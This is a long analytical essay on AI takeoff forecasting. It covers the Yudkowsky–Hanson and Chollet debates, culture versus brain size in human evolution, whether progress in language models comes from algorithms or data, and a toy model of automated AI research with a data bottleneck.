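Hanson thought that one project could overtake the world only if it had a long series of powerful insights that others lacked. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million (2^20) times as effective, and he considered even that nowhere near enough. He saw no sign of such a series in AI research, where new architectures mostly seemed to rearrange old ideas.

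Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson anticipated language models very well. Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to share what they learned, because each would in effect think in its own language. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, points out that sharing has proved fairly easy. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images and can sometimes merge two related models by averaging their weights.

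Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect to reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. Language models need a huge amount of content, as he expected, but they get most of it from ordinary text that nobody organised for them.

The distinction is hard to draw for inherited priors. When Yudkowsky asked whether babies learn from raw data, Hanson replied that they also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for. Hanson counted these priors as content, while Yudkowsky thought an AI's first version would need many of them built into its procedures. Chollet's formula has the same problem with this kind of borderline case.

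### Chollet's essay and two replies

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, published two years before that formula, Chollet argued against the idea that an AI could far surpass human intelligence by repeatedly improving itself.

Chollet argued that improving a brain alone can't raise intelligence very far, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing and an environment. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal language. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. Chollet thought that most of our intelligence is in our civilization, including its books, computers and mathematics, and that civilization as a whole will create superhuman AI. He also argued that if one part of it improves quickly,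 the others become bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky replied that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Chollet had cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist, and Yudkowsky answered with a rule for predicting coin flips that dates from the eighteenth century. After M heads and N tails:

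probability of heads = (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. A program that always gives heads a probability of 73% is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but bad for most others. The rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can learn any other bias too. A person is even more general, because a person would notice the pattern heads, tails, tails repeating, while the rule would settle on a probability of about 1/3 for heads.

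None of these predictors beats chance across all possible sequences. But the world has regularities, and some learners can use many more of them than others. This answers Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. It doesn't show how much experience a general learner would need, though Yudkowsky noted that Chollet hadn't shown this either.

In discussing isolated children, Yudkowsky compared language with sight. The visual part of the brain develops badly without light, because light was always there during our evolution and genes could rely on it. In the same way, human brains may need other people to develop properly. We therefore can't infer from the harm done by isolation how much of a child's intelligence comes from other people.

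Chollet had also argued that if brains were the limiting factor, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly. So Einstein almost certainly had no complex mental machinery that other people lack, and the differences between people are weak evidence of what a brain 100 times larger, or one with a different design, could do. Yudkowsky added that nobody would infer from the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

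Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution was that hominid brains kept growing for millions of years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours more of it only when the benefit outweighs the extra energy needed. He inferred that the benefit of extra brain tissue rose over this period, probably because the brain's "software" was improving as well. That is plausible, but the growth of culture could have had the same effect, because a larger memory is more useful to an animal that has more to learn from its neighbours.

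His best example against the importance of civilization was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed the whole human tradition of Go in three days. But most of a civilization's knowledge came from feedback that was slower and less reliable than a board game's.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with part of Chollet's essay. He thought that the individuals who changed history had rarely done it by intelligence alone, and mentioned the rather sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. Chollet had claimed that scientific progress is roughly linear, but Barak thought it was accelerating, because scientists use their results to get more results. Quantum physics, for instance, helped engineers build computers, which physicists now use for simulations. Barak also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

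Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that science hadn't been speeding up recently, and blamed bureaucracy. Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say which of them is right.

Chollet later put his case more mildly. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he said that recursive self-improvement is real and can speed things up, but typically doesn't explode because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. This claim is easier to defend than the title of his essay, but it leaves open how much faster progress could become before bottlenecks took effect, and even a tenfold increase would matter a great deal.

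### Culture as memory

People who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities, often cite human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argued that the human leap happened because culture let humans keep some of what earlier generations had learned. Before that, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and its offspring started again with little except its genes.

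Pope roughly estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. By this estimate, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The exact figure means little, because the surviving fraction of one part in 10,000 is a guess and a change in a brain isn't equivalent to a generation of selection. If the fraction were one in a billion, culture would be only about as fast as genes. History still supports the general claim, since farming and writing changed how people lived much faster than genes could have.

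AI developers don't waste learning in this way. They use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than to train millions of small ones and then delete them, as Pope explained in another posting of the essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* He therefore saw no billionfold inefficiency for an AI to escape. He still thought a fast takeoff was possible, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they actively collect data that makes them more capable, but he expected a smaller jump from these than humans got from culture.

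One critic doubted that evolution had let so much learning go to waste. Many animals imitate their parents, and in two areas of the monkey brain about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. If monkeys could already copy behaviour, they may have lacked a particular invention, such as symbolic language. AI might lack some invention of comparable importance. Another reader replied that copying without language can't pass on much general knowledge. That is probably true, but it also makes language look like a sudden breakthrough.

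Pope also said that forecasters should stop using evolution as evidence about AI altogether. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this "quite a leap" from an explanation of one event. Pope's argument weakens the analogy considerably if his explanation is complete, but the dispute about imitation suggests that it may not be.

Byrnes, who expects a sudden takeoff, replied to Pope that AI still lacked the human ability to learn autonomously, without new data from outside. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in. The language models of 2023 could not improve this way, although AlphaZero could at board games. Byrnes thought a fast takeoff might follow if someone made such learning work reliably in a general system.

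A commenter replied that this was just one example of a large, sudden improvement in algorithms, and that Byrnes had given no special reason to expect one here. The commenter thought developers would probably build inefficient versions first and improve them gradually, and said they had put little effort into autonomous learning because ordinary text was still cheap and plentiful.

Training models on problems they generate themselves is a limited version of what Byrnes described. It depends on answers that a program can check, so it seems to be spreading from one kind of problem to another rather than giving models a general ability to learn. So far, this fits the commenter's expectation better. But mathematicians can also judge which questions are worth asking, and a system that could do this in every field might still improve very quickly.

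### Testing apes and toddlers

Comparing young children with living apes can show which mental abilities distinguish humans before they have absorbed much culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests involved physical problems, such as tracking a hidden object, judging quantities or choosing a tool, and others involved social ones, such as learning a solution by watching someone or working out what a person wanted.

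The Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* reports that the children and the chimpanzees each solved 68% of the physical problems. The orangutans solved somewhat fewer. On the social problems, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about a third. In one social problem, an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. The children copied the method, while the apes, according to Scientific American, mostly bit, scratched and pummelled the tube.

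If human brains were better at everything, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of problem. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which give them access to what their group knows. Their conclusion supports Hanson's emphasis on culture, but it also means the brain had to change to use culture well.

The comparison has problems. The experimenters were human, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes with a foreign one, which Frans de Waal and other primatologists complained about at the time. The apes were also between 3 and 21 years old, so the test compared many grown animals with very young children. Human reasoning about the physical world improves a lot after the age of two, partly through teaching and partly as the brain matures. Equal scores at that age therefore don't rule out a general advantage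 in adult humans.

The result also makes learning ability harder to define. A toddler who copies an adult benefits from the adult's experience without having to repeat it. We could call this a better learning strategy or a prior that other people's actions are worth imitating. Either way, much of its value depends on having skilled people nearby.

### Human brains without the right culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects cases in which people with ordinary human brains lacked the local knowledge they needed. One is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, though Inuit families had lived in the area for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Inuit how to dress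 and travel, and his small crew did well.

Franklin's men had other disadvantages, including illness, and there were probably too many of them to live on local game. The deaths of the explorers Burke and Wills in 1861 are easier to trace to missing knowledge. They ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate a fern called nardoo, as the local Yandruwandha people did, but apparently didn't prepare it in the way that makes it safe. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and both men grew weaker despite eating large amounts. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

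Whole societies can also lose knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. The survivors went without kayaks or bows and arrows until the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make them. Nothing suggests that their brains had changed in the meantime.

Henrich's most disputed case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had far simpler tools than the mainlanders and had given up some that their ancestors used, including bone tools. Henrich's explanation is that copies are usually a little worse than the original, so a complicated skill survives only if enough people try to learn it for someone to match or beat the best teacher. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians stopped making certain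 tools because they no longer needed them.

These cases show that intelligence is a poor substitute for local knowledge when people have only a season or two to learn, but they don't show that intelligence was unimportant over longer periods. Even if it took many generations and they never understood why every step worked, humans discovered how to prepare nardoo and build kayaks, and no other ape has done anything comparable.

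### When brains grew and when culture took off

If larger brains directly caused human dominance, the two should have appeared at about the same time. These are rough averages for our ancestors and relatives:

| Time | Brain volume | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million years ago | 450 cm³ | Simple stone tools |
| 1.5 million years ago | 850 cm³ | Hand axes |
| 300,000 years ago | 1,400 cm³ | Finer stone tools, some fixed to handles |
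| 12,000 years ago | 1,400 cm³ | Farming |
| 5,000 years ago | 1,400 cm³ | Writing |

Brains roughly tripled in size while technology changed very slowly, with hand axes staying much the same for hundreds of thousands of years. Most technological change came after brains stopped growing. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours but never took up farming. So brain size alone can't explain when the later changes came, and accumulated culture is the obvious candidate.

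A brain can also improve without growing, though. Fossil skulls suggest that the human brain became rounded gradually and may not have reached its present shape until between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Changes in its wiring would leave even less trace. Yudkowsky could therefore argue that the decisive improvement came late and didn't increase the brain's volume. But such an improvement would still be hard to credit for farming or writing, since people invented both independently in several parts of the world, long after their ancestors had separated.

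### Why the credit can't be divided

Culture helps only brains that can use it. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee named Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to obey many spoken requests but never learned to talk. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts partly explain this, but later attempts to teach apes sign language didn't produce anything like human conversation either. Ape brains gain little from human culture, though Henrich's explorers show that human brains can also do very badly without the relevant cultural knowledge.

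A simple calculation shows why it is hard to say which cause mattered more. If each generation invents new techniques equal to 3% of those it already knows and forgets 5%, the stock of techniques shrinks by 2% per generation. Better brains could reduce the forgetting to 3.5%, or larger groups could raise the rate of invention to 4.5%. Either change alone would still leave the stock shrinking by 0.5% per generation. With both, it grows by 1% per generation and is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years.

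In this example, someone comparing groups with and without the better brains would attribute all of the growth to the brains if the groups were large, and none of it if they were small. The actual rise of humans probably had many more than two causes, and better brains and richer culture seem to have reinforced each other. It also happened only once, so nobody can observe how large-brained apes would have done without language, or how long a slightly worse learner would have taken to invent farming.

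The rise of humans supports Yudkowsky's claim that a modest change can have enormous effects if it completes a feedback loop. It gives much less support to his view that the change must be in the architecture of a single mind. It is also a poor guide to takeoff speed, because it was sudden only by evolutionary standards and took thousands of generations.

AI systems start with most of written human culture and can copy what they learn exactly, so they may already have gone through the change that mattered most for humans. But they might lack something else, such as the autonomous learning that Byrnes described, and we can't infer from human history how much difference adding it would make. Developers can study that question better by training an old algorithm on new data, or a new algorithm on old data, and seeing which improves the results more.

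## Progress in language models: better algorithms or better data

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less computing newer models need to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a 2023 model took 16 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train and scored 60% on a test, and a 2025 model got the same score with 10^22. The computing required fell by a factor of 16 in two years, or a factor of 4 per year. This yearly factor is the usual estimate of algorithmic progress.

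Better data can reduce the compute needed to reach a given score, just as better algorithms can. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10^20. One team could invent a training method that reaches the same score with 10 billion tokens of the same text. Another could keep the old method but delete spam that makes up half the text and teaches the model nothing. Both would then need 0.6 × 10^20 operations, and an observer who knew only the dates, scores and operations would credit each with a factor of 2, though only the first team would have built a better learner.

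An algorithm can also reduce the computation needed for training without helping the model learn more from its data. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few parts of the network, which reduces the operations per token, but the model may have to train on just as many tokens. A high yearly factor therefore doesn't imply that sample efficiency is improving. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that it has improved much in recent years.

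### From 3 times a year to 60

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 230 models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 3 a year. The data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a single capability score that they calculated from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that:

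capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computing, and b covers everything else that improves a model, including algorithms and data. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training method and data. The average k across the three families was 0.168. Without the rise in b, developers would have needed e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much computing each year to make the same progress.

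Because k is in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies a yearly factor of about 4, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies about 20. Allowing for other errors as well, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the yearly factor.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the three estimates, 16 to 60 times a year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. It measures catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model's performance falls. Later developers can train on the leader's outputs, and they may tune their models to benchmarks that are well known by then. Reasoning models also do much of their computing when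 they answer, which doesn't count as training. The catch-up rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models can improve.

All three estimates compare whatever models companies happened to release, which can badly distort the results. Anson Ho, the lead author of the first two papers, gives an example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computing. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 paper assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the best methods also used the most computing, the paper would attribute some of their success to computing and its estimate would be too low, while the estimate would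 be too high if those companies used the least.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with similar halving times, between 6 and 8 months. The agreement may be partly luck, because one estimate comes from loss, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of open models. Anson Ho's own guess for all of training is a factor of 10 a year, and he gives 80% odds that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

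### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible for this progress. They took a small modern transformer, put back the older version of one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the earlier switch to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

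This was far too little to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for the whole period, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with the size of the training run. Before transformers, most language models were LSTMs, which compress all the preceding text into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back at each earlier word. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer, and to reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the trend gives a factor of 352.

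They attribute another factor of 3.7 to a change in how developers allocated their computing. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla work showed that most large models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360. The transformer and the Chinchilla change account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed only about 20% of the gains to the transformer, though it warned that this could be too low if transformers also made it easier to use more computing.

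If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was two inventions becoming more valuable as budgets grew. The measured rate of progress then depends on which older model is the baseline. As training compute grows, mixture-of-experts models pull ahead of LSTMs by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. A forecaster who extrapolated the 63% would be predicting gains over an obsolete method. Even the Chinchilla improvement consisted of training models on more text for their size, so only developers who had the text could benefit.

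Algorithmic improvements that work best at scale are also hard to use, or even notice, without more chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* mentions the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which did well with less than a tenth of the training chip-hours of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek-V3's most useful improvements help mainly in large training runs.

The extrapolation runs from LSTMs trained with less than 10^17 operations to 2023 budgets about 100,000 times larger. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The work can't determine how much of the progress came from data, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets and measured loss on a fixed kind of text. Better training text could help a model answer questions without helping it much to predict the text used to measure loss.

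Some evidence suggests that training methods can improve quickly on their own. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard, and only the training approach may change. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, cutting the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two. But part of the speedup comes from code that runs faster on particular chips, and some of the tricks may not work on a large model.

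### New text for old methods

Drawing on his experience in the field, Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the recent algorithms have had a tiny effect compared with better data. His main exception was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, though he noted that it also depends heavily on its datasets. Anson Ho finds the claim plausible partly because architectures have changed so little. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain in training efficiency each year would make the later model's training about a million times more efficient. The differences in their design don't seem big enough to explain a gain of that size.

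Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest text came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks, because models trained on different text can't be compared fairly by loss.

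With 10^19 operations of training, the newest text was worth a 12-fold increase in computing and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold increase. These gains overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their product of 44. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 versions of both gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. If we count the data first, it supplies a factor of 12 and the recipe adds just 1.25. If we count the recipe first, it supplies 3.7 and the data adds about 4. On a logarithmic scale, the data's share therefore ranges from about half to about nine-tenths, depending on the order.

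Which text is "better" also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes research papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the old Reddit links. But the benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and a programming test might have reversed the result.

The experiment may exaggerate the importance of data for the largest models, because bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of it and still learn the rest. Patel and Han add that many inventions in model design were valuable because they stopped large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment doesn't measure. Their yearly factor of 1.57 is well below the usual estimates, so it probably leaves out gains that appear only at larger scale or in later stages of training.

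### How content gets into a model

The collections in that experiment were mostly selections from the same scrapes of the web. Developers now have several other ways to give a model content:

| Source | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A model trains on the outputs of a stronger model | A stronger model |
| Synthetic data | A model writes problems and solutions, and a checker discards the wrong ones | A reliable checker |
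| Expert data | Specialists write worked examples, explanations and marking schemes | A lot of skilled labour |
| Training environments | A model attempts a simulated task many times and learns from a reward | A realistic task and a way to score it |

Distillation can make algorithmic progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the BERT language model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would suggest a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but its developers needed a trained BERT to make it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. Distillation can spread an ability with little compute, but on its own it doesn't show how to produce an ability that no model has yet.

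Patel thinks distillation explains why open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Anyone can pay to use a model and collect its answers, while the company keeps its training methods secret. This is some evidence that progress comes from better data, but methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change employers.

Synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), it seems to have been fairly effective so far at filling gaps in mathematics and programming. AlphaZero's games against itself were data of this kind. Some people would call synthetic data an algorithmic improvement, because it comes from computation rather than from the world. For a forecast, this classification matters less than whether there is a way to check the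 answers.

Training environments extend the method to longer tasks, such as fixing a program. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of using computing power to produce data, since the model tries a task hundreds or thousands of times and learns from the attempts that worked. This helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will probably find a solution to learn from in a few thousand tries, but one that solves it once in a billion almost certainly won't.

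Companies therefore pay experts to show the model roughly what a good answer looks like first. Patel cites job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write exemplary market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the companies that supply them earn billions of dollars a year. This would hardly be necessary if the model had a general ability to learn office work. But some of the spending may reflect how much customers will pay for reliability in a particular job.

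### How much could continue without new data

Suppose Anson Ho's factor of 10 a year is right, and that data supplied between half and nine-tenths of the logarithmic gain in the leading models, as it did in Patel and Han's experiment. Better algorithms alone would then give a factor of between 1.2 and 3 a year. Nobody has tested whether those proportions hold for the leading models, so this only illustrates how wide the uncertainty is.

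That range also differs somewhat from the share of progress that could continue without new outside data. Better filtering counts as data progress, but it uses text that developers already have. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Patel and Han, noted that much of this work consists of training models on different selections and seeing which does best, and that automated researchers could do it. But the gains from filtering are limited. If only a tenth of a collection is useful, a perfect filter raises efficiency tenfold, and no further gain is possible. Gains from synthetic data in mathematics and programming could continue for longer. Some of the algorithmic gains, however, would stop if developers got no more chips, since they come from using existing inventions on a larger scale.

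Recent figures from OpenAI show that progress in pretraining can speed up sharply, but they don't show why. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports its models' loss, measured as log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means (if the logarithm is natural) that it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. A recent model scored about 0.76, or 47%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

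OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a small part of it to AI doing the work. It doesn't say how much came from data. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without being a better learner. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts it.

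He points out that the curve barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became much more capable in those almost three years. Nearly all of that improvement came from post-training, where companies use the most expert data and training environments. Too little information about post-training is public to estimate a trend, so forecasters can't yet tell whether most of the progress would have continued without new data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that a shortage of data would slow an explosion without stopping it, but experiments on language models have so far been too small and too focused on pretraining to show by how much.

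## Automated AI research: what a takeoff forecast assumes about data

If nobody knows how much of past progress in language models came from data, we will also struggle to predict what would happen if AI systems took over the research. The usual growth model doesn't treat data separately, so we have to add it.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025) describe the basic model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They imagine AI systems that can do everything a remote AI researcher does, and they hold the computer hardware fixed. In their toy version, one such system writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers.

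Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how fast the good ideas run out. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second takes 6 papers, which two researchers write in 3 months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, at which point the toy model reaches infinite efficiency, though real software would run into physical limits first.

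Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers they need.

Eth and Davidson summarize this in a single number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done in the field doubles. For one doubling of software, that total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software also doubles the speed of research, so:

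time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 1, every later doubling also takes a month. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think that may be roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress from software and hardware together.

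### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the doubling time of total research by the doubling time of software efficiency. Image-recognition software doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If total research on it doubled every 12.6 months, r was 1.4. Eth and Davidson take their estimates for particular fields from Epoch AI, which used a more careful version of this method. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured research by the number of people publishing papers. The last column applies the formula above.

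| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 77% |
| Boolean satisfiability (making a logical formula come out true) | 3.5 | 61% |

The estimate for reinforcement learning is the most relevant to learning ability because it measures how much less experience the systems need, while the other estimates concern computing. It suggests that research has improved sample efficiency quite fast. But researchers can reduce the experience a system needs by having it compute more, as they did with Atari games, and this is harder to do when the hardware is fixed.

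The estimates are also uncertain. For image recognition, they range from 0.8 to 2.4. Counting authors also ignores changes in how good the average researcher is. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that also covers language models, finds that the estimates lie on both sides of 1 and that the available measures of research and its results are very imperfect.

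Eth and Davidson raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4, because the figures mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining and new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more computing power for experiments each year, and automated researchers with fixed hardware would not. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2, it would take about 71% as long.

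They think automated researchers could partly get around this limit by running smaller, better-designed experiments. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But some methods only show their value in large training runs, as the comparison of transformers with older networks suggested. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this dependence on scale weak evidence against extrapolating past algorithmic progress, and says it could support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

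### Adding data to the model

Eth and Davidson count better training data as a software improvement, and Epoch AI includes data in what people call algorithmic progress. This grouping works for describing the past, but using it in a forecast assumes that automated researchers could keep improving the data as human researchers have.

We can see how much depends on this by separating the two. Suppose that:

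research ability = software^0.6 × data^0.4

Suppose research ability rises with the 0.6th power of software and the 0.4th power of data. These powers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Doubling both software and data then doubles research ability, while doubling software alone raises it by about 52%. If the returns, r, are 1.4, as for image recognition, and data stays fixed, the effective returns are 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is below 1, so growth fades.

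If the data supply rises with the square root of software quality, software four times as good brings twice as much data. Data then contributes another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the power. The effective returns are 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, so growth accelerates.

| Data | Effective returns | Each doubling of software | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no difference to research | 1.4 | 18% faster than the last | 4.8 months |
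| Grows with the square root of software | 1.12 | 6% faster | 7.8 months |
| Fixed | 0.84 | 8% slower | 14.7 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, which raises research ability 256-fold if data grows and 64-fold if it doesn't. The ten doublings take less than twice as long with fixed data as with growing data, although only the case with growing data is an explosion. For a government with a year to prepare, the starting speed could matter more than whether r is just above or just below 1.

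Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result:

- With fixed data, growth still accelerates if r is above 1.67, which is within Eth and Davidson's range.
- With r at 1.4, it accelerates despite fixed data if data's power is below about 0.29 and software's is correspondingly higher.
- With the original powers, data has to grow by at least 22% for each doubling of software.

Multiplying software by data also assumes that better software can always make up for a shortage of data, though at a steadily worse rate. If researchers needed the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, better software would soon achieve nothing without more data. If software could fully replace data, the shortage would matter less and less, and the effective returns would rise towards 1.4. But r comes from years when the supply of data was growing, so even 1.4 may be too high once the supply stops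 growing.

Whether data can grow with software depends partly on whether a system can produce its own data. If a system proves a thousand useful theorems and trains on them, it gains knowledge, which counts as more data in this model. If it instead finds a better way to search for proofs, its software has improved. Either change would raise its score on a mathematics test, but the theorems would mostly help with more mathematics, while the better search might also help with other problems.

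### Practice that a datacenter can't provide

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most human activities the relevant data would stay fixed while the AI stayed inside a datacenter. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI that improves itself against tests to get better at those tests but not much better at anything else.

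Reed starts from the claim that models become good at the tasks they are trained on. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says an engineer spends a week on each one to correct a single failure in a leading model. Like Patel, he takes this work as a sign that the training doesn't generalize well.

He argues that for most jobs, companies have text about the work but no record of people doing it. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares training on text about other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. A model may write convincing advice about the card game Dominion and still play it badly.

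In the formula above, zero relevant data gives zero research ability, however sample-efficient the software is. But most activities probably have some relevant data. Someone who has read a hundred accounts of negotiations has learned something about negotiating, even if a few real ones would teach them more.

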